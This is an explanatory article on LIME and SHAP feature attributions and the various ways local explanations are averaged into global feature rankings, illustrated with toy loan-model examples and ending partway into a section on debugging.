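# Averaged LIME and SHAP explanations as a global view of a model: their use in debugging and their manipulation in audits

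## How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output for a single case. Both give each input feature a number that represents how far it pushed the output up or down. Developers often average these numbers over many cases to rank the features a model relies on in general, then use the ranking to look for faults in the model. Auditors may search the same ranking for signs that a model uses race or gender. Both uses depend on what the individual numbers mean, and the usual bar charts make them look easier to interpret than they are.

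A bank might use a model to score loan applications. Each input to the model, such as income, age or time in the current job, is a *feature*. The model's output for one applicant, such as a probability of 0.8 that she will repay, is a *prediction*. The model is a *black box* if the people examining it can submit cases and read the outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. This can be because the bank keeps the code secret, or because the code is open but the model has too many parameters to understand by reading them.

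A *local explanation* explains one prediction. Here, it is a list of scores, one for each feature, and a feature's score is called its *attribution*. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a loan model, where attributions show how influential each feature was in the decision on a specific applicant. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) contrasts this with a global explanation, which concerns the model's decision-making as a whole.

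A toy model makes it possible to check everything by hand. Let $a = 1$ if the applicant has a job and 0 if not. Let $b = 1$ if she has been with her present employer for at least two years and 0 if not. The model is

$$f(a,b) = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.2ab$$

which gives four possible outputs:

| Has a job ($a$) | Two years with present employer ($b$) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
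| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The applicant is in the top row. On their own, the job adds 0.3 and the tenure adds 0.1. The last term of the formula adds another 0.2 only when both are present, so that 0.2 belongs to neither feature alone. LIME and SHAP have different rules for dividing it.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME is based on the idea that even if a model is too complicated to summarize briefly, a simple linear formula may describe it well enough close to one case. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any kind of model, since it only requires submitting inputs and reading outputs.

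1. Alter the case. LIME makes many copies of the applicant's record and changes some of the features in each. It describes every copy by a string of ones and zeros, where 1 means "as in the real case" and 0 means "changed".
2. Query the model. LIME submits each altered copy and records the output.
3. Weight the copies. Those close to the real case get a large weight, those far from it a small one.
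4. Fit a sparse linear model, meaning a weighted sum of only a few features, to the recorded outputs.
5. Read the coefficients of that linear model. They are the attributions.

In symbols, for a case $x$, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is its string of ones and zeros. The bracket contains the difference between the black box's output and the simple model's. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the real case grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, and in the original paper it excludes models with more than $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features directly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a form of regression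 that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyzed how LIME's software for tabular data handles numerical features by default. LIME divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. To build an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature, then draws a value from a truncated bell curve fitted to the data in that bin. A feature scores 1 if its new value lands in the same bin as the applicant's. Each coefficient therefore applies to a range, such as "income in the second quarter". LIME measures distance by counting the features that landed in a different bin, so a value just over a bin boundary is as far away as one at the other end of the scale.

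Two applicants who share all their bins get the same LIME explanation, apart from noise, while an applicant whose income crosses a boundary may get a completely different one. The noise comes from the random draws, which make the coefficients differ between runs on the same applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of altered copies grows, and in their experiments they usually reported 100 runs per case. They also found that when the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features the model ignores get zero, apart from noise. But with models that split the data into boxes, as decision trees do, they found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts.

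LIME's attributions depend on the width $\sigma$. Suppose LIME draws the four rows of the loan table equally often, and each changed feature halves a copy's weight. The best-fitting linear model then attributes 0.43 to the job and 0.23 to the tenure, and it outputs 0.78 for the applicant herself, compared with the real 0.8. With a width so small that changed copies carry almost no weight, the attributions approach 0.5 and 0.3. These are the drops in output from changing one feature at a time, and *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues that LIME always tends to this limit as the width shrinks. If the width is so large that every copy counts equally, the attributions are 0.4 and 0.2.

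So the job's score moves between 0.4 and 0.5 with no change in the applicant or the model. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) says that a very large width makes LIME approximate the model at a global scale, while a very small one makes only the immediate neighbourhood count. The method does not determine which of these the user should want.

Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. One can, however, measure how well the simple model fits the altered copies and report that with the scores. They warned that a good fit near one case does not carry over to the whole model, since features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

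### SHAP: dividing a difference among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in a 1953 paper. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as players and the model's prediction as the payoff. Others had already applied Shapley values to predictions, but Lundberg and Lee added new ways to compute them and a common framework that also covers LIME.

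The rule is easiest to grasp as a procession. Begin with no features known, reveal them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output moves as each arrives. Then do the same for every possible order and average the movements. Written as a formula for $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

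where $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of features that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is what $i$ adds on joining the group. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

For the loan applicant, let a feature that is not yet known take its value from a *baseline*, a comparison case, and let the baseline be (0,0): no job and no tenure. The output starts at 0.2. If the job arrives first, the output rises to 0.5 and then, with the tenure, to 0.8, so each feature adds 0.3. If the tenure arrives first, it adds only 0.1, taking the output to 0.3, and the job adds the remaining 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives

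- job: (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4
- tenure: (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

Each feature's score is what it adds alone plus half of the shared 0.2. The two scores sum to 0.6, which is the prediction, 0.8, minus the baseline prediction, 0.2. Shapley attributions always sum to this difference. This is the *efficiency property*, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. LIME does not guarantee it. Its scores for the same applicant summed to about 0.67 at the middle width and approached 0.8 at the narrowest.

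The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, and the scores for a combination of two games are the same combination of their separate scores. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but the theorem doesn't determine how to define $v(S)$, just how to divide the payoff once someone has defined it. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that people define $v(S)$ in so many ways that the uniqueness result is meaningless for explaining models.

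Most models cannot run with a blank field, so SHAP must choose values for the features it treats as unknown. It usually takes them from *background data*, a set of records often drawn from the training data. To compute $v(S)$, SHAP keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$, fills in the rest from a background record, and runs the model. It repeats this for every record in the set and averages the outputs. Efficiency still holds, with the average prediction over the background data as the baseline prediction.

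*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the result equals a plain average of single-baseline Shapley values, one for each background record, so the effect of the background is easy to trace. Suppose the set holds two people: the jobless baseline from before and someone who has just started a job, (1,0). When the applicant is compared with the new starter, her job gets a value of 0 because both have one, and her tenure gets the whole difference of 0.3. Averaging the two comparisons gives 0.2 for the job and 0.25 for the tenure, so the tenure now ranks first. The two values sum to 0.45, the gap between the applicant's prediction of 0.8 and the average background prediction of 0.35.

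Neither ranking is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with an even simpler model, the product of two features, and conclude that each set of scores is valid relative to its own baseline. Some baselines are still poor choices. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that setting every absent feature to zero can give counterintuitive scores, because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. For a feature such as gender, it depends on how someone coded the data.

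Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute because the formula runs over every group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each feature added. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. SHAP therefore includes several methods for computing the scores. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, uses LIME's regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights makes the regression return the Shapley values. Those weights are infinite for the case with every feature present and the case with every feature absent, so the linear model must match both outputs exactly. In the loan example, these outputs are 0.2 and 0.8. The two rows in between get equal weight, and the scores are again 0.4 and 0.2. When there are too many groups to enumerate,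 Kernel SHAP samples them, and its scores become estimates.

### Applicants who do not exist

Both methods test the model on *synthetic inputs*, which are altered or recombined cases. Some of these are impossible in real life. The third row of the loan table, for example, describes a person who has no job but has spent two years with her present employer. The model still outputs 0.3 for this case, and that output affects the real applicant's scores. When tenure is added before the job, the 0.1 credited to tenure and the 0.5 credited to the job both depend on it.

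This often happens with larger models. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that tabular LIME draws each feature independently, so features that are tightly correlated in the training data may be uncorrelated in the altered copies. SHAP uses real background records, but combining part of one with another person's application can break the same correlations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as an "out-of-distribution" problem, meaning that the inputs fall outside the range of cases the model learned from. The explanation of a real applicant's result can therefore depend on how the model treats unrealistic applicants.

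Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging over the values that absent features tend to take among people who match the applicant on the known features, rather than filling them in from any background record. If the known features include two years with the present employer, for example, the filled-in values would always include a job. Lundberg and Lee treated replacement without this condition as an approximation, which is accurate when the features are independent. The *conditional* version is harder to compute because it requires estimating how the features depend on one another.

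*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the effect with a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always agree. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the ignored feature a score of 0.25, half of the total, because its value reveals the first feature's value. Replacement without conditioning gives the ignored feature zero. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data on 442 diabetes patients, where the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the seven of ten features that their linear model didn't use.

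Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Janzing and colleagues think it is, and argue that the supposed approximation is the right definition, since dropping a feature should mean intervening on that input and leaving the others unchanged. Others want an explanation to credit indirect influence of this kind, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Replacement without conditioning seems better suited to showing which inputs the model's formula uses, while the conditional version is more useful for showing what information reaches the decision by any route. A SHAP score is therefore hard to interpret unless its producer states which version it is.

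### What an attribution does not claim

Under the convention described in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025), the sign of an attribution shows whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down, and its absolute size shows how important the feature was. Readers can easily infer more from the number than this.

The job's score of 0.4 is an average over two orders of adding the inputs, not the amount the output would fall if the applicant lost her job. Changing only the job input lowers the output by 0.5. Actually losing the job would also end her tenure, and the output would fall by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2.

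The score also does not show that having a job makes people repay their loans. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person from the inputs fed into the algorithm. The inputs cause the output in the sense that the computer calculates the output from them, but the attribution does not show how the true features relate to repayment outside the computer. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which hold even more rarely. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a variant that includes such causal knowledge in the calculation, which ordinary SHAP does not.

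An attribution does not establish whether a model is fair. A large score for a *sensitive feature*, one such as race or gender whose use may be unlawful or unfair, is a good reason to look further. A score of zero is only weak reassurance, because a model that never reads an applicant's race may still read her postcode, which can act as a *proxy feature*, a permitted item that carries information about a forbidden one. If the model does not read race, replacement without conditioning will give race a score of exactly zero, even if the bank's decisions differ sharply by race. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the conditional version may instead give a significant score to a feature the model does not use, and so lead an analyst to believe that the model is sensitive to it. Neither version measures how approval rates differ between groups or shows whether a difference is justified. Hwang and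 colleagues quote Deck and colleagues, who say that explanation tools are no "ethical panacea", only one of many tools for working on fairness, alongside those built to audit for bias.

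## How explanations of single predictions are averaged into a global ranking

The loan applicant's scores, 0.4 for her job and 0.2 for her tenure, describe one prediction. To see what the model relies on more generally, a developer explains many applicants' predictions and collects the attributions in a table with one row per applicant and one column per feature. The applicants in the table are the *explained sample*. The developer then reduces each column to one number and ranks the features by that number. The result is an *averaged explanation*, usually a bar chart with the longest bar at the top.

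There are many ways to reduce a column to one number, and they can rank the same features in opposite orders from the same local explanations. In the formulas below, $\phi_i(x_k)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in case $k$, and $m$ is the number of explained cases.

### One set of attributions, several rankings

Most SHAP bar charts show the *mean absolute attribution*:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl|\phi_i(x_k)\bigr|$$

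Features are ranked by how far each one moves a prediction on average, whether up or down. The SHAP software package computes this average by default. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools, and all ten relied on such rankings somewhere in their work. *φ-Table* (2025) describes ranking by size as still the common way to report SHAP for a whole model, usually without direction or uncertainty.

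The standard method still leaves some choices open. Okeson and colleagues describe averaging over the training data. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of tiny fat particles used to reach organs other than the liver, instead averages over test cases held out from training. It also merges the score for "this value is missing" with the score for the value itself. Anyone who merges scores has to decide whether to add them before or after taking absolute values, because opposite signs cancel only if the scores are added first.

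The *signed mean* keeps the signs:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\phi_i(x_k)$$

It measures whether the feature pushes predictions up or down on balance. The *root mean square* removes the signs by squaring, which gives large attributions extra weight:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\phi_i(x_k)^2}$$

Okeson and colleagues propose further summaries to set beside the mean absolute attribution. The *range* is the largest attribution minus the smallest, with signs kept:

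$$\max_k \phi_i(x_k)-\min_k \phi_i(x_k)$$

A large range means that the feature matters a great deal for at least one case, which may be an outlier or a data error. Since a single case can produce it, they also define a *typical range*, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which picks out features that matter for a larger group. Their *frequency in the top three* is the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions:

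$$\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{k : |\phi_i(x_k)| \text{ is among the three largest in case } k\}$$

Each case adds one count to each of the three features with the largest attributions, and the sizes of the attributions have no further effect on the ranking. Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that the number three is arbitrary.

Suppose a model has three features and its output is not a probability, so a feature's score can exceed 1. A developer explains its predictions for ten cases. Feature A scores +0.4 in five of them and −0.4 in the other five. Feature B scores +0.1 in all ten. Feature C scores 2.0 in one case and 0 in the other nine. The last row of the table counts how often each feature ranks first, rather than in the top three, because all three features would be in the top three every time.

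| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | A, C, B |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | C, B, A |
| Root mean square | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.63 | C, A, B |
| Range | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | C, A, B |
| Share of cases in which the feature ranks first | 90% | 0% | 10% | A, C, B |

Feature A ranks first or last depending on the formula. A developer who wants to know what usually drives the predictions would rank A first, because it has the largest attribution in nine of the ten cases. C matters more to someone looking for rare but drastic effects. The mean absolute attribution ranks C second with a score of 0.2, a value that C does not have in any of the ten cases.

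*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score a chatbot's answers, uses a summary that gives yet another order. It ranks the features within each case and takes the harmonic mean of each feature's ranks, which gives first places heavy weight. For the ten cases, the results are about 1.05 for A, 2.07 for B and 2.5 for C. A lower number means a higher rank, so B is now above C. The study also reports the mean absolute attribution and the correlation between a feature's value and its SHAP score. The correlation restores some of the information about direction. If A's score is positive whenever its value is high and negative whenever it is low, the correlation will be positive even though the signed mean is zero.

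### When the signed mean is zero

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) calls the signed mean of SHAP scores pointless because it is guaranteed to be near zero, and objects that the mean absolute attribution has no theoretical foundation. The first objection is correct in one common set-up, where the same people make up both the explained sample and the background data.

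Each single-record comparison in a SHAP score changes sign when the two people swap places. The loan applicant's job scores +0.4 against the jobless baseline, and the job feature scores −0.4 when the jobless person is explained with the applicant as the baseline. If the same people serve as both the explained records and the background records, every comparison occurs once in each direction, so the signed mean of every feature is exactly zero. This holds for any model, provided that SHAP fills in absent features from the background records and computes the scores exactly.

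When the two sets of people differ, the signed mean is informative. By SHAP's efficiency property, the signed means of all the features add up to the average prediction for the explained sample minus the baseline prediction. If the scores in the ten-case example come from SHAP, their signed means of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.3, so the average prediction for the ten cases is 0.3 above the baseline. Feature C accounts for two-thirds of that gap and feature A for none. An analyst can use the same sum to divide a gap in average predictions between two groups of people among the features.

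### Averaging LIME's scores

LIME's linear models contain only a few features each, so most features score zero in most explanations. This is especially true of text, where the features are words and any one document contains only a small part of the vocabulary. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted words that help to explain many documents to get a high global score, and for text they defined it as

$$I_i=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl|\phi_i(x_k)\bigr|}$$

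In the ten-case example this gives 2 for A, 1 for B and about 1.41 for C. The order always matches that of the mean absolute attribution, because every feature has the same number of cases and taking a square root preserves order. The root only narrows the gaps, so that A's score is twice B's instead of four times B's, as it is by the mean absolute attribution. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, describe LIME's global score as the square root of the summed squares, a different formula that would put C first.

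Van der Linden and colleagues identify two assumptions behind LIME's score. The first is that a large attribution in one document is more important than a small one in another, and the second is that a word that occurs more often is more influential. They doubt that either always holds. The size of a LIME attribution depends partly on how many features the explanation contains and on the prediction it approximates, so attributions from different documents may not be comparable. Common words can also rank highly just because they occur so often. If "the" scores 0.01 in each of 1,000 reviews, its total is 10, while "dreadful", with 0.5 in each of ten reviews, has a total of 5.

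Their first alternative is the *average over occurrences*, which divides by the number of cases in which the feature has a non-zero score:

$$\frac{\sum_{k}|\phi_i(x_k)|}{\#\{k:\phi_i(x_k)\neq 0\}}$$

Now "dreadful" scores 0.5 and "the" scores 0.01. In the ten-case example, A and B keep their scores of 0.4 and 0.1, but C rises to 2.0, because the nine cases in which it scored zero no longer count. The formula assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If a word matters a lot for one topic and hardly at all for others, its average score will be too low for the first topic and too high for the rest.

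Van der Linden and colleagues therefore propose a third score for models that sort cases into classes. They first compute LIME's global score separately for the cases in each class and convert the results into shares $p_{ci}$, the part of feature $i$'s importance that falls in class $c$. They then measure how evenly the importance is spread, using the entropy $H_i=-\sum_c p_{ci}\log p_{ci}$, and mark down features that are spread widely:

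$$\left(1-\frac{H_i-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_i$$

Here $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies across all features. A word whose attributions all fall in one class keeps its full LIME score, while the score of the word spread most evenly across classes drops to zero. This weighting suits someone who wants to know which words distinguish the classes, but it would be a poor choice for an auditor because a feature that affects decisions in every class could drop out of the ranking.

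To make scores comparable between explanations, Ahern and colleagues multiply each absolute attribution by its share of the total in its own explanation, then average over the explanations that use the feature. In the ten-case example this gives about 0.29 for A, 0.02 for B and 1.6 for C. C again ranks first because its one non-zero score makes up most of the total in its explanation.

### What the average measures in a linear model

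A linear model is a good test of these summaries, because its formula already shows how it uses each feature. Let

$$f(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

and let $\mu_i$ be the mean of feature $i$ in the background data. In a weighted sum, averaging over the background values of an unknown feature has the same effect as setting the feature to its mean. Revealing feature $i$ therefore replaces $w_i\mu_i$ with $w_i x_i$, whichever other features are already known. Every order of arrival gives the same movement, so the Shapley average is

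$$\phi_i(x)=w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

Lundberg and Lee give this formula for independent features. The formula also holds for correlated features if SHAP fills in background values, but conditional SHAP requires independence. The baseline prediction is $w_0+\sum_i w_i\mu_i$, which equals the constant $w_0$ when every feature has a mean of zero.

Suppose now that the explained sample has the same means as the background data, and that $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$, the usual measure of how widely its values spread. The root mean square of the attributions is

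$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_k w_i^2\,(x_{ki}-\mu_i)^2}=|w_i|\,\sigma_i$$

where $x_{ki}$ is the value of feature $i$ in case $k$. The coefficient passes through the root as its absolute value, and what remains is the definition of the standard deviation. If the developer has first rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, the score is just $|w_i|$, the size of the coefficient. Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023), in *CIMLA*, a tool for finding differences in gene regulation, chose the root mean square over the mean absolute attribution for this reason: it agrees with how people already rank features in linear models.

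*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) proposes ranking features by the variance of their attributions, for similar reasons. Variance ranks features in the same order as the root mean square when their signed means are zero, but it can mislead otherwise. In the ten-case example, feature B has a variance of zero even though it adds 0.1 to every prediction.

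The factor $\sigma_i$ makes a feature's root mean square independent of its units. If a lender's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income, and incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, income's root mean square is 0.2, whether the model records it in pounds or in thousands of pounds. But the same factor makes the root mean square depend on who is in the sample. If the model also subtracts 0.5 for a past bankruptcy, which one applicant in a hundred has, this yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Its root mean square is therefore about 0.05, a quarter of income's, even though a bankruptcy lowers an applicant's score by as much as £50,000 of income raises it.

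Bankruptcy scores even lower relative to income when features are ranked by mean absolute attribution. In a linear model, this equals $|w_i|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean. If incomes follow a bell curve, that distance is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives income a score of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for bankruptcy. The ratio between the two scores rises from 4 to 16, although the model and applicants are the same.

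Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, objects to calling any of these averages importance. He argues that in decision theory, the importance of a feature in a linear model is its weight, while a Shapley value measures influence relative to a baseline. His example is a student's average grade, weighted by course credits. The credits are each course's importance, and influence arises only when the student is compared with a reference group. If everyone got the same mark in the course with the most credits, that course would have a SHAP score of zero for every student. Främling has a point about the word, but an average that depends on the population can still be useful. It measures how much the feature separates these particular cases, which may well be what the developer wants to know, though not how strongly an unusual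 value would affect someone's prediction.

The linear result also depends on which output the developer explains. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, is linear in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the outcome occurs) but not in the probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that a feature's global importance for log-odds is proportional to its coefficient times its standard deviation, but that there is no such formula for probabilities. In simulations with a million samples, the two outputs gave equal importances only when the log-odds varied little from case to case.

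### Moving predictions and improving them

None of these summaries uses the true outcomes, such as whether each applicant repaid, so they cannot measure whether a feature improves the predictions.

A feature can have a large mean absolute attribution without helping the model predict correctly. Suppose a lender numbers applications as they arrive, and its model predicts a 0.8 chance of repayment for even numbers and 0.2 for odd ones, ignoring everything else. Half the applicants repay, and repayment is unrelated to the application number. The average prediction is 0.5, so the application number's attribution is always +0.3 or −0.3, and its mean absolute attribution is 0.3. Yet the model separates good borrowers from bad no better than chance.

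*Permutation importance* measures a feature by what happens to the model's errors. The developer shuffles the feature's values among the cases, leaves everything else alone, and records how much the error grows:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_k,f(\tilde{x}_k)\bigr)-L\bigl(y_k,f(x_k)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $y_k$ is the true outcome, $\tilde{x}_k$ is the case with the shuffled value, and $L$ is the *loss*, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Shuffling the application numbers replaces one set of useless numbers with another, so the permutation importance is zero, apart from chance. The application number is the only feature this model uses, but the usual interpretation of such a result, as Främling gives it, is that the model ignored the feature.

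Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, list several methods related to permutation importance. One draws the replacement values from cases that resemble the original in their other features, which avoids some of the impossible combinations that shuffling creates. Another, leave-one-covariate-out, retrains the model without the feature and compares the errors. This measures something different, because a feature on which the original model relies heavily can score close to zero if the retrained model can get the same information from another feature.

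Shapley values can also divide up performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). In place of the prediction for one case, the payoff that SAGE divides is the reduction in average loss when the model knows the features in $S$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,\bar{f})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f_S(X_S))\bigr]$$

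where $\bar{f}$ is the model's mean prediction and $f_S$ is its prediction after averaging over the features outside $S$. As *iSAGE* (2023) explains, the scores add up to the improvement over using the mean prediction for everyone. For the application numbers there is no improvement to share out. With squared error as the loss, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an average loss of 0.25, and the model's own predictions give 0.34. The number's SAGE score is −0.09, so the model would do better without it.

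The signed mean, which can look useless as a summary of ordinary SHAP scores, becomes meaningful when a positive sign means that the model moved towards the truth. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, explain the probability that the model gives to each case's true outcome, then average those attributions with their signs. The resulting scores add up to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(x')\bigr]$$

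where $f_y(x)$ is the probability given to the true outcome $y$, and $x'$ is a random case unconnected with it. The first term is the accuracy of a model that picks its answers at random according to its own probabilities. This differs from ordinary accuracy, which counts how often the most probable answer is right. In the lender's case the true outcome gets 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The average is 0.5, the same as for random cases, and the application number again earns nothing.

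For debugging, mean absolute attribution is more useful here than a loss-based score, because it puts the application number at the top of the chart, where someone may notice that the model shouldn't be using it. It is also more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether gender affects a bank's decisions. Gender could affect them a great deal without improving accuracy, and a score based on accuracy could then be zero. Loss-based scores are better for deciding whether a feature is worth keeping, but they require true outcomes, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

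The dispute over how to treat absent features also applies to SAGE. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that SAGE's conditional version can credit a feature the model does not use. Sarpong and Commey warn against using any global Shapley score to decide which features to keep, citing counterexamples in which the Shapley rules do not lead to a good selection.

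### Showing cases in place of a ranking

Ribeiro and colleagues did not intend LIME's global score to be the final product. They used it to choose a few cases whose explanations a person would then read in full. They called the method *submodular pick*. It starts from a budget $B$, the number of explanations the reader has the patience for, and looks for the set $V$ of at most $B$ cases with the greatest coverage:

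$$c(V)=\sum_i I_i\;\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some case in } V \text{ has } |\phi_i(x_k)|>0\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature adds its global score $I_i$ only once, no matter how many of the chosen explanations it appears in. This discourages choosing several similar cases.

Finding the best set is intractable for large samples, so the method builds a set one case at a time, always adding the case that increases coverage most. The gain from adding a given case never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity. This guarantees that the resulting set reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

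In the ten-case example, nine cases show only features A and B, and each has a coverage of 2 + 1 = 3. The remaining case also shows C, which raises its coverage to about 4.41, so the method picks it first. A reader with time for only one explanation would see C's attribution of 2.0, which the mean absolute attribution had reduced to 0.2, but would not learn that C appears in only one case out of ten. After that pick, no other case adds coverage. Because the method uses absolute values, coverage does not increase when it shows both a case in which A raises the prediction and one in which A lowers it.

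Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulation to compare submodular pick with choosing cases at random. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. These features were related to the outcome in the training and validation data, but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of models whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. A simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better model more often when LIME was combined with submodular pick than with random cases, especially when the user saw only a few explanations.

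The researchers also asked people recruited online to choose between two models that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One model scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the newsgroups that supplied its training data, but only 57.3% on separate web pages. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Each person saw six explanations per model, with up to six words in each, and 100 people took part in each version of the test. Most picked the model that did better on the web pages, and more did so when submodular pick had chosen the cases.

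Both tests show that the chosen cases are more useful than random ones for a particular task. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the tests do not establish that those cases represent how the model behaves overall. The method maximises the number of important features shown, which led it to choose the least typical case in the ten-case example.

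## How developers use averaged explanations to debug models

*Debugging* a model means finding and fixing the cause of its faults. Test accuracy can miss some faults, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data and share their defects. A model can therefore score well on test data for a reason that will fail in use. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls these faults "right for the wrong reasons" bugs and says that people debug with explanations because they hope to catch them. It also cites work by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that the people using explanations of deployed models are mostly engineers and scientists looking for bugs.

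### Why developers turn to the chart

A bar chart of averaged attributions saves developers from reading every local explanation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses a hospital dataset with 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. At ten seconds per local explanation, reading them all would take more than 400 hours, and plotting the attributions one feature at a time would require 2,185 plots. A bar chart can show the top twenty features on one page.

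Averaged explanations also work for models that nobody can read, such as the models of 1,000 decision trees that Lundberg and colleagues used in speed tests. Their exact method for trees made it practical to explain whole datasets. They estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations of their kidney-disease data alone.

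Finally, an expert who has never seen the code can check the chart. A doctor, for example, knows that a patient's record number should not predict survival. The ten developers in the preliminary study by Okeson and colleagues, who worked in fields such as medicine, finance and retail, used their rankings to check that the top features matched their expectations, choose which features to study closely, and show colleagues what the model had learned. One called the ranking "somewhat arbitrary" but thought it could at least show whether the model relied on reasonable features. Some complained that the rankings miss rare features with a large influence.

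The ten interviewees were probably keener on explanation tools than most developers. Okeson and colleagues recruited some of them because they had written about SHAP or a similar package, or had contributed code to one. But the researchers did not design the interviews to ask about rankings, and all ten interviewees still brought them up.

### From a suspicious bar to a corrected model

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict repayment and tests it on 1,000 past loans that weren't used in training, 800 of which the borrowers repaid. The model predicts 96% of the outcomes correctly. Predicting that everyone repays would be correct for only 80%, so the model looks excellent.

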